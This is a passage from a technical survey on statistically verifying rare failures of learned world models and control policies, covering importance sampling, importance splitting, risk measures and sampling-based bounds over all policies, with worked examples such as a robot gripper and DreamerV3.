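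Waymo's driverless taxis have since come close to that distance. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that they had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, about 3% of the 8.8 billion miles. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely distinguish Waymo from the average driver. Injuries are easier to measure because they are far more common. Human drivers would have caused about 200 reported injuries over the same distance, and Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable drivers. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions in the article that the software keeps changing. The current policy is therefore only one of many that drove the 270 million miles.

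A world model can simulate many runs of a fixed policy without endangering anyone, but at $p = 10^{-6}$ nearly all of them simulate only uneventful driving. Importance sampling and importance splitting are two families of methods that devote more of the computation to runs that are likely to fail.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a robot gripper carries an object for 30 steps. In the world model, the gripper slips with probability 0.01 independently at each step, and it drops the object if it slips six times or more. By the binomial formula, the probability of a drop is $p \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-7}$. Plain sampling would need about 207 million runs to estimate $p$ with a relative error of 10%.

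The analyst can instead simulate a gripper that slips with probability 0.2. Now 57% of runs end in a drop, which is far too many, but the analyst knows by how much the change has inflated the probability of each run. Let $P(\omega)$ be the probability of a run $\omega$ in the original model and $Q(\omega)$ its probability under the altered one, the proposal. The analyst multiplies each result $X_i$ (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) by the likelihood ratio, or weight:

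$$\hat p_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i\, w(\omega_i), \qquad w(\omega) = \frac{P(\omega)}{Q(\omega)}.$$

The average of this estimate over many repetitions is exactly $p$, because $Q$ cancels:

$$\sum_\omega Q(\omega)\, X(\omega)\, \frac{P(\omega)}{Q(\omega)} = \sum_\omega P(\omega)\, X(\omega) = p.$$

The cancellation requires $Q(\omega)$ to be above zero for every failing run that the original model can produce. A run with exactly six slips has the weight

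$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.2}\right)^{6}\left(\frac{0.99}{0.8}\right)^{24} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-6},$$

and each further slip makes the weight about 25 times smaller. With this proposal, a relative error of 10% takes about 420 runs instead of 207 million.

The reduction in runs depends on knowing how the gripper fails. Suppose that in one run in 100,000 the camera freezes at the start, and the gripper then drops the object no matter how well it grips. The true failure rate is now about $1.05 \times 10^{-5}$, 22 times the earlier rate. An analyst who doesn't know about the camera and samples 420 runs with the raised slip rate has a 99.6% chance of never seeing it freeze. The estimate will then again be about $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$, with a small estimated variance and no sign of the missed failure.

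Seeing the camera freeze once would probably not help either. In the original model, about three quarters of runs have no slips, so most runs with a frozen camera have none. With the raised slip rate, only 0.12% of runs have no slips, and a slip-free run with a frozen camera occurs about once in 81 million runs, compared with once in about 135,000 under plain sampling. If the camera instead freezes in a run with six slips, the weight is so small that the estimate barely changes. The estimator is still unbiased because, on the very rare occasions when a slip-free failure appears, its weight of nearly 600 makes the estimate far too high, which offsets the usual underestimates.

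Every proposal has this weakness somewhere, because its probabilities add up to 1 and making some runs more likely makes others less likely. One precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from the original model and compute the weights for the mixture. No weight can then exceed 10, and the analyst finds unexpected failures at least a tenth as fast as with plain sampling.

The weakness also affects the confidence interval. Analysts usually compute one from the sample variance of the weighted results using a normal approximation, which holds only as $N$ grows and fails badly if the sample has missed a failure mode. The sound methods that Budde and colleagues recommend for rewards would apply, but they need a limit on how much a single run can contribute. If the analyst can prove that every drop involves six slips, the limit is $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and the interval is narrow. Without that proof,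 the limit is the weight of a slip-free run, nearly 600, and the interval is too wide to be useful.

### Choosing the proposal by cross-entropy

The ideal proposal would draw only failing runs, each in proportion to its original probability. Every weight would then equal $p$, and a single run would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing $p$, so the cross-entropy method instead searches a family of easily sampled distributions for the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal.

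The method also needs a score for each run that shows how close it came to failing, such as the number of slips or the smallest distance to an obstacle. It then works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, starting with the original model.
2. Set a temporary bar that the worst tenth of the runs reach, or use the real failure condition if at least a tenth reach that.
3. Refit the proposal to the runs that reached the bar, counting each run by its weight.
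4. Repeat until the bar is the real failure condition, then draw fresh runs from the final proposal and compute the estimate.

For the gripper, the family's only parameter is the slip probability, and refitting sets it to the weighted average share of steps with a slip. With batches large enough to ignore sampling noise, the temporary bar over four rounds is one, three, five and six slips, and the slip probability rises from 1% to 3.8%, 10.2%, 16.8% and 20.1%. The 20% used above was therefore almost the best value available.

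Realistic problems have many more parameters. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, note that the cross-entropy method discards most of each batch, and that in high dimensions, samples from its usual Gaussian proposals concentrate in a thin shell. An improved version replaces the hard threshold with a smooth one, so that every run contributes to the fit. It still converges slowly for very small $p$, because its proposals have light tails and seldom produce extreme values. Gao and Karniadakis add a heavy-tailed component, whose share of the mixture shrinks over the rounds, and remove surplus components automatically. On their test problems, this converged faster than the improved version and gave more accurate estimates.

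According to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025), a method that keeps refitting a single proposal around its best sample can settle on one way of failing and neglect the rest. Helal and Elvira instead run several proposals side by side and weight each sample against the mixture of all of them. The search is then more likely to cover several known regions, but a region that no proposal reaches still contributes nothing to the estimate.

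### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the model's probabilities alone. It divides the way to failure into levels, each close enough to the last that a fair share of runs gets there, and restarts copies from the states that do. For a car these might be successively smaller distances to the vehicle in front, the last being zero. If $F_1, \dots, F_m$ are the events of reaching each level, with $F_m$ the failure itself, then

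$$p = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots \Pr(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

In the fixed-effort version, the analyst starts $n$ runs from the beginning and saves the state of each one that reaches level 1. The analyst then starts $n$ new runs from these saved states with fresh random numbers, saves the state of each one that reaches level 2, and so on. The estimate of $p$ is the product of the success rates at each level.

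Suppose there are six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, so that $p = 10^{-6}$. In the ideal case, every state saved at a level has the same chance of reaching the next one. With $n$ runs per level, each success rate then has a relative variance of $(1-0.1)/(0.1n) = 9/n$. The relative variances of independent factors approximately add, so the estimate of $p$ has a relative variance of about $54/n$. A relative error of 10% corresponds to a relative variance of 0.01, which requires $n = 5{,}400$, or 32,400 partial runs over the six levels, compared with $10^8$ complete runs for plain sampling.

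Using many levels can take fewer partial runs than using a few, as long as no single step is rare. Twenty levels, each with probability 0.5, would take about 40,000 partial runs, compared with about 400,000 for two levels, each with probability 0.001.

Real problems differ from the ideal case because the saved states don't all have the same chance of reaching the next level. If half of the states at some level have a 20% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 10%, but the estimate also depends on how many states of each kind the analyst saved. In the worst case, none of the saved states can go further and the estimate is zero.

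How close a problem comes to the ideal depends on the importance function, which assigns each state a number that should rise with the chance of failure from that state. For the diver rule, the function has to compare the submarine's depth with the number of steps left on the countdown, because either one alone would be a poor measure. A submarine ten steps below the surface is in no danger with 25 steps left but is close to a violation with 11.

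*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde et al., 2025) studies this problem in models of equipment failure. In its introductory example, a backup battery needs replacing every 9.8 to 12 time units, the replacement takes up to 0.1, and the power grid fails after 18 to 20. The system goes down only if the grid fails during a replacement. An importance function based only on which parts are broken gives every run the same value at the start, when both parts are working. But the quickest route to failure requires two early battery replacements and a late grid failure, and the timer values the model draws at the start can already rule this out. The paper's method searches backwards from the failure to find which timer values can still lead to it, and measures the distance to it by the number of remaining events.

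The method was tested on a system of four components that have to fail in a fixed order. Finding the true probability, about $5.2 \times 10^{-7}$, took 318 million plain runs and 30 hours. The estimates in the table are in units of $10^{-7}$.

| Method | 50,000 runs | Time for 50,000 runs | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 ± 0 | 16 s | 1.8 ± 3.6 |
| Splitting without timers | 0 ± 0 | 277 s | 7.1 ± 7.0 |
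| Splitting with timers, search depth 10 | 3.3 ± 2.6 | 271 s | 4.3 ± 1.4 |
| Splitting with timers, search depth 22 | 4.7 ± 4.3 | 583 s | 11 ± 4.6 |

With 50,000 runs, neither splitting without timers nor plain sampling found a failure, and splitting took 17 times as long. Both methods returned the interval "0 ± 0", a known error of the normal approximation when a sample contains no failures. For the plain runs, a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval would have contained the true value, although its upper limit of $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$ is 140 times that value. The deepest search did worse than the search with depth 10. Failure takes only ten events, so the extra levels added time without bringing runs closer to failure. The deepest search's interval after 30 minutes misses the true value, but one miss is weak evidence that a 95% interval is unreliable.

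Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) followed up with two improvements in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*. The first redraws a running timer, given how long it has run, so that a promising state doesn't depend on one lucky draw. The second stops runs that can no longer reach the failure before the time limit. They tested both on the four-component system, a larger one with $p \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ and a pair of queues with $p \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Redrawing helped most in the larger system, and early stopping helped in the queues. Precision was still modest, with a typical interval from one of the timer-based methods extending 47% of the true value to either side after 20 minutes in the larger system.

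The 2026 paper describes the statistical guarantee as asymptotic and says that only experiments support the gains. The Clopper-Pearson interval can't simply replace the normal one, because runs that restart from the same saved state share a past and are not independent. An analyst could repeat the whole splitting procedure many times and treat each estimate as an independent number between 0 and 1. Sound methods for bounded values would then apply, but without a tighter upper limit on the estimates than 1, they would need millions of repetitions to support a bound near $10^{-6}$.

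### Learned failure predictors

The backward search needs an explicit model of which event can follow which, and a neural world model lacks one. The alternative is to train a second network to predict failure. The safety critics in the 2023 shield already do something similar by estimating future cost from a latent state, and an analyst could use their output as an importance function. Training such a network for a good policy is difficult because a good policy produces hardly any failures to learn from.

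*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gets around this by training the predictor on data from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often. It assumes that the final agent fails in much the same situations. The predictor then chooses starting situations for testing the final agent, and importance weights correct for that choice to keep the estimate unbiased. In tests on simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, this method found failures and estimated their rate orders of magnitude faster than plain sampling, in minutes to hours instead of days. Plain sampling could miss failures entirely, even with as much computation as the training had used.

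The obvious way to use a predictor turns out to be useless. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of failure from starting situation $x$. If the analyst draws starts in proportion to $P(x)f(x)$, the variance is the same as for plain sampling, even if the predictor is perfect. The best proposal is proportional to

$$P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

Suppose 1% of starts fail one time in a hundred and the other 99% fail one time in a million. Plain sampling needs about 990,000 runs for a relative error of 10%. The square-root rule draws half of its runs from the dangerous starts and needs about 39,000. Drawing in proportion to the failure probability $f$ takes 99% of the runs from the dangerous starts. The other starts are then sampled so rarely that each failure among them carries a very large weight, which makes the estimate as noisy as plain sampling.

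The assumption about earlier agents can also fail. Training may remove a weak agent's failures and introduce one that only a skilled agent can reach, for example by driving faster. The predictor will then give low scores to the starts that lead to this new failure, and the estimate will be too low in the same way as with the frozen camera.

### What a latent world model allows

In some respects DreamerV3 suits these methods better than a real environment, where the probabilities of events such as gusts of wind are unknown. All the randomness in a DreamerV3 rollout comes from distributions that the program computes explicitly, namely the actor's probabilities for each action and the dynamics predictor's probabilities for each class of each latent variable. An analyst can sample from altered versions of these distributions and multiply the ratios of original to altered probabilities to get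 the run's exact weight.

Splitting needs a way to save a state and restart from it many times. For DreamerV3, this means copying the recurrent state, the latent state and the state of the automaton that tracks the rule. With a horizon of 30 steps, the idealised 32,400 partial runs take fewer than 972,000 model steps, the number RECREG's shield uses for 64 actions. Neither splitting nor importance sampling can speed up sampling from one start if the policy and the model are both deterministic, because there is no randomness to redraw or reweight.

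Importance sampling is harder to apply than splitting because a rollout contains so many random draws. In the first version of DreamerV3, a 30-step rollout samples 32 latent variables per step, which makes 960 draws, not counting the actions. Most of these draws don't affect a given failure, and altering their probabilities only adds noise. If the draws are independent and the changes increase the mean square of the weight by 2% per draw, together they increase it by a factor of $1.02^{960}$, or about 180 million. That would cancel the whole benefit of importance sampling at $p = 10^{-6}$. A usable proposal has to alter the few draws that lead towards failure and leave the others almost unchanged.

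Very small probabilities in DreamerV3 may also depend little on the game, because the 1% uniform mixing keeps every latent class at a probability of at least 0.0003. Suppose that a rollout fails whenever two particular variables take two particular classes at the same step, and that the network assigns both classes zero probability before mixing. The mixing alone makes the probability of failure about $10^{-7}$ per step, or $3 \times 10^{-6}$ over 30 steps. A rare-event method would report this failure rate even though it comes from the training setting.

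### Failures missing from the training data

Importance sampling and splitting both estimate $p_{\text{model}}$, so neither can correct a model that assigns the wrong probability to a failure. A model trained on data without failures has had little chance to learn the right one. Ten million training steps contain about 333,000 non-overlapping 30-step stretches. Even if all of them were independent and free of failures, the failure rate per stretch could still be as high as $9 \times 10^{-6}$ at 95% confidence. If the model gives a rate of $10^{-8}$, that estimate depends on how the network extrapolates, and the data can't confirm it.

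Training also barely penalizes errors in the model's probabilities for such events. Suppose an event happens once in a million steps and the model's probability for it is a thousand times too low, at $10^{-9}$. This error adds an average of about six millionths of a nat per step to the loss, and DreamerV3 stops reducing that part of the loss once it falls below 1 nat. Importance sampling could then estimate the model's $10^{-9}$ to within a few per cent, but the narrow interval would hide the thousandfold error. By the simulation lemma, a guarantee at the level of $10^{-6}$ over 30 steps would need a model error per step below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$.

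The problem is less severe when a rare failure consists of common events. The gripper slips once in 100 steps, so ten million steps contain about 100,000 slips, enough to learn the slip rate to within a fraction of a per cent of its true value. A model that has learned this rate can predict the chance of six slips even if its training data contain no drops, provided that slips are independent. But if one object in a thousand is greasy and slips with probability 0.1, the average slip rate rises only from 1% to 1.009%, while the failure rate rises about 150-fold, to $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$. A model that has learned the average rate but missed the greasy objects will look accurate on nearly every recorded run.

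Rare-event simulation was developed for models in which people specify how failures occur. In the power supply model that Dengler and colleagues simulate, people specified how long each part lasts and how it fails, so the rare combinations follow from stated assumptions that an engineer can dispute. In a world model, the corresponding assumptions are spread over millions of weights.

Adding staged failures to the training data would show the model what a failure looks like but not how often failures happen, because whoever staged them chose the frequency. The true frequency has to come from real operation or from separate measurements of the causes, such as how many objects are greasy.

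Rare-event methods are still useful for finding failures to test on hardware, even when the estimated failure rate is unreliable. A single failure confirmed on hardware is informative, however unlikely it was under the model. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, because the search can only find failures that the model can simulate.

### Measuring how badly a run fails

A scratched bumper and a head-on collision count equally toward a failure rate if both break the rule. Near misses, which are far more common than failures, don't count at all. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) scores each run by its margin, the smallest distance from breaking the rule at any step. If a car must not touch a wall and the closest it gets is one metre, its margin is 1. If the run breaks the rule, the margin is negative,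 and its size is the amount by which the rule was broken. The margin can also be used as the score in the cross-entropy method or to set the levels for splitting.

They then summarise the bad end of the distribution with two measures from finance. Severity is the margin with its sign reversed. The value at risk at 99% is the severity that only 1% of runs exceed, and the conditional value at risk is, for a continuous distribution, the average severity of that worst 1%. If two controllers each break the rule in 1% of runs, one by a centimetre and the other by half a metre, they have the same failure rate but very different conditional values at risk.

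Both measures need a bound that allows for sampling error. For the value at risk, Cleaveland and colleagues take the observed quantile at a higher level, raised by

$$c_N = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{\pi^2 N^2}{3\delta}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the mathematical constant. For the 99% level, the observed quantile exists only if $c_N$ is at most 0.01, which takes about 139,000 runs at $\delta = 0.05$. Like Okamoto's bound, the formula uses the same margin of error everywhere in the distribution. Its margin is also wide enough to hold at every $N$ at once.

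An analyst who fixes $N$ in advance can do far better with a simpler argument. The chance that 299 independent runs all stay below the true 99% quantile is $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%, so the worst severity among them is an upper bound on the value at risk with 95% confidence. For a severity that only one run in a million exceeds, the same argument requires about three million runs. The zero-failure bound needs as many for a failure rate of one in a million, so measuring severity doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for the extreme tail.

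The conditional value at risk is harder to bound, since a single enormous value that the sample missed could raise the average without limit. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore assume that severity can't exceed a known worst value $b$. (Their printed formula uses the risk-level symbol for the size of the tail, although their definition uses it for the rest of the distribution.) For the worst 1% of runs at 95% confidence, the bound equals $b$ until the analyst has about 15,000 runs. Even with 1.5 million, the analyst has to assume that a tenth of the tail sits at $b$. A car's speed and mass might give a reasonable $b$, but a loosely chosen one will dominate the result.

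Margins have one advantage when the model is imperfect. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that if the real trajectory always stays within a distance $\Delta$ of the simulated one under the same random disturbances, either measure of severity differs by at most $\Delta$ between the two systems. (Here $\Delta$ is a distance, not the tolerated failure rate.) An error of 20 centimetres in the predicted position therefore changes the estimated margin by at most 20 centimetres, even if the predicted and real states never match exactly, in which case the simulation lemma would guarantee nothing. However, the condition has to hold in every run. If the real gripper meets a greasy object and the simulated one never does, the two trajectories separate by the full length of the fall.

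## Worst-case guarantees over all policies

Nearly all the guarantees described so far, for common failures and for rare ones, hold for one fixed policy. If $p(\pi)$ is the failure probability under policy $\pi$, then SMC estimates $p(\pi)$ for the policy that produced the runs. A stronger claim is that no policy fails with probability above some limit, and that claim is about

$$p_{\max} = \max_\pi\, p(\pi).$$

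An upper bound on $p_{\max}$ would remain valid throughout training because it covers every policy the training could produce, whereas an estimate of $p(\pi)$ applies only until the next update changes $\pi$.

### Which choices are open

If the agent may do anything, $p_{\max}$ is usually uninteresting. A submarine can always pick up a diver and stay down, so for the diver rule the maximum is close to 1. The maximum becomes useful when a shield restricts the agent's actions, or when the agent's policy is fixed and someone else makes the remaining choices. For example, a car with a fixed policy might share a hand-written simulator with one other driver, who can brake, hold speed or accelerate at each step. If we don't know how often the driver does each, model checking treats the choice as nondeterministic, meaning that the model lists the options but gives them no probabilities. The simulator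 is then an MDP whose actions are the other driver's moves, and a "policy" is one way that driver might behave.

DreamerV3 as it stands can't be used to check the worst case over another driver's behavior. It takes only the agent's own actions as input, so its learned probabilities already reflect how everyone else behaved in the training data. Checking the worst case would require a world model that takes the other driver's actions as a separate input.

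Many SMC tools resolve the open choices uniformly at random without notifying the user. Suppose that braking leads to a crash with probability 0.2 and the other two moves are harmless. Random choice then gives a crash rate of about 0.07, which is the average over the three moves. It is below the maximum of 0.2 and doesn't match the rate for any driver who always makes the same move. More runs make the estimate of this average more precise, but they can't separate the policies, because each run chooses at random again.

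### A policy in a single integer

The obvious alternative is to draw many policies at random and check each one with ordinary SMC, but writing a policy down takes a table with one entry per state. For three options in 8,000 states there are about $10^{3817}$ such tables, and for larger models even one table won't fit in memory. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to avoid the table, now known as lightweight strategy sampling. ("Strategy" and "scheduler" are other words for policy.) In its simplest form it works like this:

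1. Draw a random integer $\sigma$, for example one of 32 bits. This integer identifies the policy.
2. In a state $s$ with $k$ available actions, join the bits of $\sigma$ to the bits of $s$ and put the result through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
3. Divide that number by $k$ and use the remainder to pick the action from a fixed list. If the hash is 2,914 and the driver has three options, the remainder is 1. Counting from 0, that is the second option, and the driver holds speed.
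4. Draw the next state from the model's probabilities, using a separate stream of random numbers, and return to step 2 until the run ends.
5. Repeat the run with the same $\sigma$ and fresh random numbers in step 4, as often as the desired precision requires. Then draw another $\sigma$.

Since the same $\sigma$ and $s$ always give the same action, each integer defines one policy. The simulator stores only the integer and the current state, so its memory use stays constant.

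The hash has to include the state. If the program merely fixed the seed of a random number generator for the choices, the driver's fifth move would be the same in every run, whatever the car had done in the meantime. Legay and colleagues went further and hashed the whole history, so that the policy can react to the past as well. They do this without storing the history. The hash starts at $h_0 = \sigma$, and each new value $v_i$ of $b_i$ bits updates it by

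$$h_i = \left(h_{i-1}\, 2^{b_i} + v_i\right) \bmod m,$$

where $m$ is a large prime.

This method fails on a latent world model. DreamerV3's recurrent state practically never repeats, so after the first few steps each run reaches states that no other run has reached, and the hash returns a new pseudo-random action for each state. The runs of a single "policy" then behave as if their actions were chosen at random, and nearly every integer gives the same failure rate.

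One remedy is to hash only a few coarse features, such as depth, oxygen and the diver countdown. Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024), in *Digging for Decision Trees*, added this option to their tool for a model of truck dispatching in an open-pit mine. It also makes good policies easier to find there, because there are fewer to draw from. But a policy with less information can be weaker, as *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (2017) shows for systems with random timers. In one example, a policy that uses the time at which a timer will run out reaches its goal with probability 3/4, while one that uses only the order in which the timers will run out can't do better than 1/2. The worst driver might also depend on a detail the analyst left out of the hash. A finer grid of features keeps more detail, but then more cells need the right action, so bad policies become rarer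 in the sample.

### Moving the budget to promising policies

Checking many policies tends to overstate the highest failure probability. Suppose 4,000 policies all fail 1% of the time and each gets 100 runs. The unluckiest will typically fail six times, so the highest estimate will be about 6%, six times the true maximum. As the number of policies grows, the highest estimate drifts towards 1 whatever the true values are. Legay and colleagues correct for this by allowing each of $M$ policies a smaller chance of a wrong result, $1-(1-\delta)^{1/M}$, so that all $M$ estimates are right with probability $1-\delta$. For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, Okamoto's bound requires 26,492 runs for one policy and 67,937 runs each for 4,000 policies, an increase of only about 2.6 times per policy.

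That is still 272 million runs, and most of them simulate policies that were obviously harmless after the first hundred. Smart sampling, which D'Argenio and colleagues introduced in 2014, shifts the runs to the policies that look worst. It has three stages, here with a budget of 100,000 runs per round.

The first stage balances breadth and depth by running 317 policies 317 times each. Suppose the highest failure rate among them is about 0.2. A policy with that rate usually fails within a few runs, so 317 runs each was wasteful. The second stage therefore draws 20,000 new policies, runs each only $1/0.2 = 5$ times, and keeps those that fail at least once. If one policy in a thousand is close to the worst, the first stage had only a 27% chance of including one. The new batch contains about 20, and about 13 of them are kept after the five runs. In the last stage, the algorithm divides 100,000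 runs among the remaining policies, discards the half with the lower failure rates, and repeats with twice as many runs per policy until the estimates are precise enough. Because each round halves the number of policies, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of that number.

D'Argenio and colleagues tried this on standard models from the verification literature. One is a wireless network protocol in which devices choose when to transmit, and they estimated the probability of a second collision within a given time. Smart sampling took 1.2 million runs per estimate, compared with 272 million for the even split, and the results were very close to the true values. Another model, of six tourists trying to agree on a meeting place, has about $5 \times 10^{16}$ states, too many for exhaustive analysis. They looked for the policy with the lowest probability of a meeting and got 0.496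 and 0.745 for two time limits, in a few tens of seconds on 64 processor cores. The true minimums, which they inferred from smaller versions of the model, are 0.5 and 0.75.

However, on a self-stabilising protocol, which is supposed to recover on its own from any faulty state, the estimates differed from the true optimum by more than the stated error of 0.01. This is consistent with the stated confidence, which covers only the policies that the algorithm drew. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that it implies nothing about the distance to the best or worst policy overall.

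### A bound from one side only

D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, explain the limits of evidence from sampled policies. They look for the best trade-offs between several goals, such as getting the most use out of a satellite without draining its battery, but the same argument applies to a single failure rate. If a sampled policy's failure rate has a sound interval from 18% to 22%, then $p_{\max}$ is at least 18% with the stated confidence, because the worst policy fails at least as often as the sampled one. No finite number of sampled policies gives an upper limit, because the sample may not include the worst policy. Knowing the probability of drawing the worst policy would allow a stronger conclusion, but finding that probability is about as hard as solving the original problem.

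Sampling can therefore refute but not confirm the claim that no policy fails more than 1% of the time. It can, however, show that a safe backup policy exists, because that takes only one sampled policy with a sound interval that puts its failure rate below the limit.

The accuracy of the sampled bound varies widely. The next table gives five of the 40 test cases from the 2025 experiments, each with two or three goals. The shortfall is the factor by which the sampled trade-offs would have to improve to match the best ones, so a shortfall of 1 means they already match. The ranges cover different variants of the sampling algorithm.

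| Model | States | Exhaustive checking | Sampling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree, depth 10 | 2,560 | 1 s | 1.5–13 s | 1.01–1.08 |
| Deep-sea treasure | 532,000 | 3.8 min | 2.4–22 s | 1.35–1.71 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6–13 s | 7.3–18.7 |
| Breakable bottles | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |
| Fruit tree, depth 30 | 2.7 billion | over 1 hour | 2.7–11 s | unknown |

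The sampling times hardly depend on the number of states. The shortfall depends on how common good policies are. A user could not have told from the sampled results that the answer for the breakable bottles was off by a factor of 40 or more.

### The combination lock

The difficulty is clearest in an extreme case, a chain of 41 states in which the last is a failure. Each of the other 40 states has two actions, one that moves to the next state and one that ends the run safely. Of the $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion) policies, exactly one moves forward in all 40 states. That policy is certain to fail and the others never do, so $p_{\max} = 1$.

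A million randomly drawn policies include the failing one with probability

$$\frac{10^6}{2^{40}} \approx 9 \times 10^{-7},$$

about one in a million. Otherwise the analyst sees a million policies with no failure at all. The zero-failure bound still applies to this result, but it limits the share of policies that fail, to about three in a million, and not the failure rate of the worst one. A 95% chance of finding the failing policy would take 3.3 trillion draws, or 38 days at a million a second. With ten more choices it would take over a century. If the identifiers have only 32 bits, even drawing all of them would probably not be enough, since there are 256 times as many policies as identifiers.

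Smart sampling doesn't help either. Every policy in its opening stage has a failure rate of zero, so it can't tell which ones are worth refining. Choosing actions at random leads to a failure once in 1.1 trillion runs. In their mining study, Budde and colleagues explain more generally that strategy sampling works when a random policy has a fair chance of being nearly optimal, but usually doesn't when many decisions must all be right before anything happens.

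Exhaustive analysis solves the lock in 80 comparisons. It starts at the failure, which has value 1, and works backwards. The state before the failure has an action that leads to it, so that state also has value 1, and the same reasoning applies back through all 40 states. This is fast because the calculation settles each state once for all policies that pass through it, whereas sampling tests whole policies one at a time, and the result for one gives no information about the next.

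### Bounds from both sides

Several methods keep the backward calculation and use sampling only to fill in the probabilities. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave the first practical one for rules without a time limit. It goes through the following loop:

1. Simulate a batch of runs and count how often each action $a$ in each state $s$ led to each next state $t$.
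2. Turn the counts into cautious lower bounds on the transition probabilities. If the runs took action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times, and $n_t$ of those led to $t$, the bound is
$$\hat P(t \mid s,a) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{n_t}{n} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}\right),$$
where $\delta'$ is the part of the allowed error set aside for this transition.
3. These bounds don't add up to 1. To get an upper limit on the failure probability, assume that all the missing probability leads to failure, and to get a lower limit, assume that none of it does:
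$$U(s,a) = \sum_t \hat P(t \mid s,a)\, U(t) + 1 - \sum_t \hat P(t \mid s,a), \qquad L(s,a) = \sum_t \hat P(t \mid s,a)\, L(t).$$
4. Work backwards through all the states, taking the action with the highest value in each, until the limits settle.
5. If $L$ and $U$ at the starting state are close enough, stop. Otherwise simulate another batch, choosing the actions whose upper limits are highest.

Steps 3 and 4 solve an interval MDP, which is an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within a range. Ashok and colleagues illustrate the update with an action that leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. If the target is a failure, the allowed error is 0.1, and five tries have produced one failure and four dead ends, then the margin is 0.48. The dead end therefore has a probability of at least 0.32, and the upper limit on failure drops from 1 to 0.68. After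 500 tries, the margin is below 0.05. An earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update on this example.

The upper limit is valid for every policy because it starts at 1 for every action and only data can lower it. An untried action therefore counts as certain failure, which also draws the search towards whatever is still unknown, as the combination lock requires. If the analyst knows that each action has a single outcome and updates the limits after every run, each run that ends safely rules out one wrong action. At most 40 runs can then end safely before one reaches the failure.

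Ashok and colleagues tested their method for 30 minutes each on 16 benchmarks with up to 83,153 states, some of them two-player games. When they supplied the number of next states each action can have, the two limits ended up within 0.01 of each other on 15 of the 16. When they supplied only the smallest transition probability in the system, the limits came within 0.1 of each other on six benchmarks and stayed at 0 and 1 on five. Some information of this kind is unavoidable, as with the unbounded properties discussed earlier. A rule with a horizon of $T$ steps doesn't need it, and $T$ rounds of the backward calculation are enough.

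### A flaw in the proofs

Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid when the loop checks the data after every batch and stops once the limits are close. Ashok and colleagues solved this by assigning half of the allowed error to the first batch, a quarter to the second, and so on. In June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues showed that six later works had used the full allowed error again in every round, so their proofs of correctness do not hold. The practical effect may be small. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which the published programs fail reliably, because Hoeffding's bound is loose. The 2019 proof by Ashok and colleagues stands, although the accompanying code had a bug and did not divide the allowed error properly.

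Their own method divides the allowed error only once, among all state-action pairs, and runs a separate confidence sequence for each pair. The program can then redirect its search after every observation instead of waiting for the end of a batch. For each pair, the version that did best directly tests which average values of the next state are compatible with the data. It doesn't estimate individual probabilities, so it avoids splitting the error further among the possible next states.

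On a set of moderately sized benchmark models, Kueffner and colleagues report that their approach needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. The baseline is their corrected reimplementation of the 2019 method, and the factor of 50 compares it with whichever method was best on each model. Their best single method needs on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method on each model, or about 38 times fewer than the baseline. Some of the gain comes from fixing avoidable waste in the old method. With Clopper-Pearson intervals and a better schedule for allocating the error, the old loop needs 5.9 times as many samples as the best method on each model, so their best single method needs between four and five times fewer samples than this well-tuned competitor.

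### The return of the state space

Two-sided limits take more memory than lightweight strategy sampling, which stores only one integer and the current state. The program keeps a count for every transition it has seen, so the table grows with the number of states and actions, and in the worst case with the square of the number of states. The table doesn't have to cover the whole system, because the guided search skips parts that can't affect the answer. In Ashok and colleagues' tests, the search visited only 7% of one protocol's 27,766 states before it had the exact value. It can't skip much when most states can affect the answer.

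An analyst might want to bound the lowest failure rate that any policy can achieve in the crude Seaquest model with its diver automaton. The 256,000 states and 18 actions make 4.6 million state-action pairs. If each pair has four possible outcomes and the total allowed error is 0.05, the formula in step 2 requires about 98,600 visits per pair, or 450 billion steps, to bound every probability to within 0.01. Confidence sequences and guidance would reduce that a good deal, but adding the five enemies would still make the table far too large for any computer, as it did for the exhaustive abstraction.

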